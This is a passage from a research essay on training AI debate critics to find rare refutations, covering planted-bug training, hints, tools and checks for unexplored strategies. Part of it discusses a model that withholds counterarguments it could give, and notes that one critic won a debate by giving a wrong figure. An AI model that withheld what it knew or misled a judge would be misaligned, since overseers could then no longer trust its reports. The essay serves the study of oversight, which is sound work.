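A developer who plants an error knows what a correct refutation should say. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. For each bug, the contractor wrote an explanation, as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. The contractor then ranked this explanation and three model-written critiques. The researchers trained a reward model to predict such rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on it.

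CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. By a rough extrapolation, a model without CriticGPT's special training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many.

Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, on natural as well as inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect the ratings were the cause, because people agreed less about which critique was best when they had no known bug to refer to. Planting bugs therefore seems to have helped mainly by making real refutations easier to recognise. The critic still had to sample an objection before training could reward it.

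The way they chose the bugs supports this reading. They asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. A bug that the critic finds 90% of the time passes this test 27% of the time, and one that it finds half the time passes 88% of the time. The test removes most bugs that the critic almost always catches, but keeps many that it can already find.

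A developer could teach a critic refutations that it never samples by training it to imitate the contractors' explanations. Zouak and colleagues trained a model on worked counterexamples in this way, and it found more counterexamples within eight attempts but stopped recognising true theorems. A training set for a debate critic would therefore need plenty of correct answers, with a reward for not disputing them.

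Planted errors also differ from the errors models make on their own. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert more natural bugs, but haven't tried it. A model can deliberately plant only errors it recognises as errors. Before Bloch's post, a model asked to plant bugs in a binary search would probably not have thought of the midpoint calculation.

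Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to other kinds of answer. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human reviewer had rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers rated flawless. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but picking out suspicious answers is also useful.

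*Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics in two stages, first to recognise errors and then to give useful advice. It includes examples where the trained critic found an error that an earlier version, trained only by imitation, had missed. These are only a few examples, and the earlier version might have found the same errors if it had been sampled more times.

### Hints during training and tools

A hint can make a rare refutation common during training. Suppose the hint "consider very long lists" raises the refutation rate for Bentley's program from 1 in 100,000 to 5%. A group of 64 replies then has a 96% chance of including a refutation. The developer removes the hint from the prompt before updating the weights, so that the critic learns to produce the refutation without it.

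The update has to treat the refutation as an example to imitate. Reinforcement learning often corrects for samples from a different distribution by weighting each one according to how likely the model was to produce it under the original prompt. Refutations are 5,000 times rarer without the hint, so this correction would shrink their effect by about that much and cancel most of the benefit.

Hints of this kind are a proposal for debate critics. The nearest experiment is *CATPO* (2026), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems by sampling a tree of partial solutions. If every branch ends in a wrong answer, the method finds the earliest point from which all continuations fail. The same model then identifies the specific error there and uses this diagnosis to write corrected continuations, which the method adds to the tree.

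A debate critic could get similar help. After 64 failed replies, another copy of the model might notice that all of them tested short lists. But *CATPO* can check each answer to identify the failed attempts. A critic's loss in a debate is harder to interpret, because there may have been no flaw to find, or the judge may have rejected a good objection. The hint also has to be specific. In *VIBEPASS*, telling models that a program had a bug led only half of them to write better tests.

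A critic that can run code can search for a bug instead of reasoning its way to it. Bentley's program fails on lists of more than 2³⁰ entries, and Java allows just under 2³¹. The critic might test random list lengths, with each range from one power of two to the next equally likely. About one test in 31 would then expose the bug, a refutation rate of 3%, although the computer would need more than four gigabytes of memory. No such search would find the 256-bit password from the earlier example. Even with random search, models broke few of the programs that Sinha and colleagues tested.

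Tools can also help the judge. One critic won a debate by giving the random walker's average as 4, when it was 5. A judge that ran a simulation would have caught the error.

### Checking for strategies the critic never tried

A developer also needs to know whether training has missed any refutations. Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, propose six ways to gather evidence that debaters aren't missing large rewards:

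1. Train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
2. Draw many samples from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much reward the debaters ought to be able to find.
3. Use interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, to work out whether training stopped improving because it reached an equilibrium or because it failed to explore.
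4. Use singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how networks learn, to look for extra training data that would have an unusually large effect on the reward.
5. Study models that someone has deliberately trained to avoid good strategies, to learn which techniques force them to explore.
6. Freeze the proposer and continue to train the critic against it.

Buhl and colleagues describe these ideas as early and strongly expect that a solution will need new techniques for looking inside models. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the Institute's plans, Pfau (2025) said of the hoped-for results from singular learning theory that "we're pretty far from such results." Pfau also suggested searching for inputs that would elicit a counterargument the model has learned but isn't using.

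All these checks are meant to catch a model that withholds what it could say, so some of them fail on refutations that are merely rare. Searching for a withheld counterargument finds nothing if the model has none to withhold. A model that predicts the value of exploration learns from strategies someone has already tried, so it is least reliable for refutations unlike any seen before.

Sampling from a trusted model works for both problems, within limits. If 10,000 samples contain no refutation, the model's refutation rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). A trusted model with different training data could be especially useful, because it may miss different errors. A model that had read Bloch's post could refute Bentley's program at once, even if it were weaker than the critic in other ways.

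The frozen-proposer check is closest to methods that researchers have already tested. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to help a fixed code generator correct its programs. The critic's feedback raised the share of programs that passed their tests, and it also helped a stronger generator that the critic hadn't trained with. This is some evidence that a critic's skills carry over, but the generator was cooperating, and the critic didn't have to persuade a judge. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic against a frozen proposer, but they used the true answers to reward correct verdicts, whereas the proposed check rewards the critic for beating the proposer.

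A developer could calibrate the check by choosing a lie with a known refutation, estimating how rarely the critic produces that refutation, training a proposer to tell the lie, and seeing whether further training leads the critic to refute it. If the critic fails on a planted lie with a refutation rate of 1 in 100,000, then its failure to find anything against the real proposer is little evidence that the proposer isn't telling lies that are equally hard to refute.
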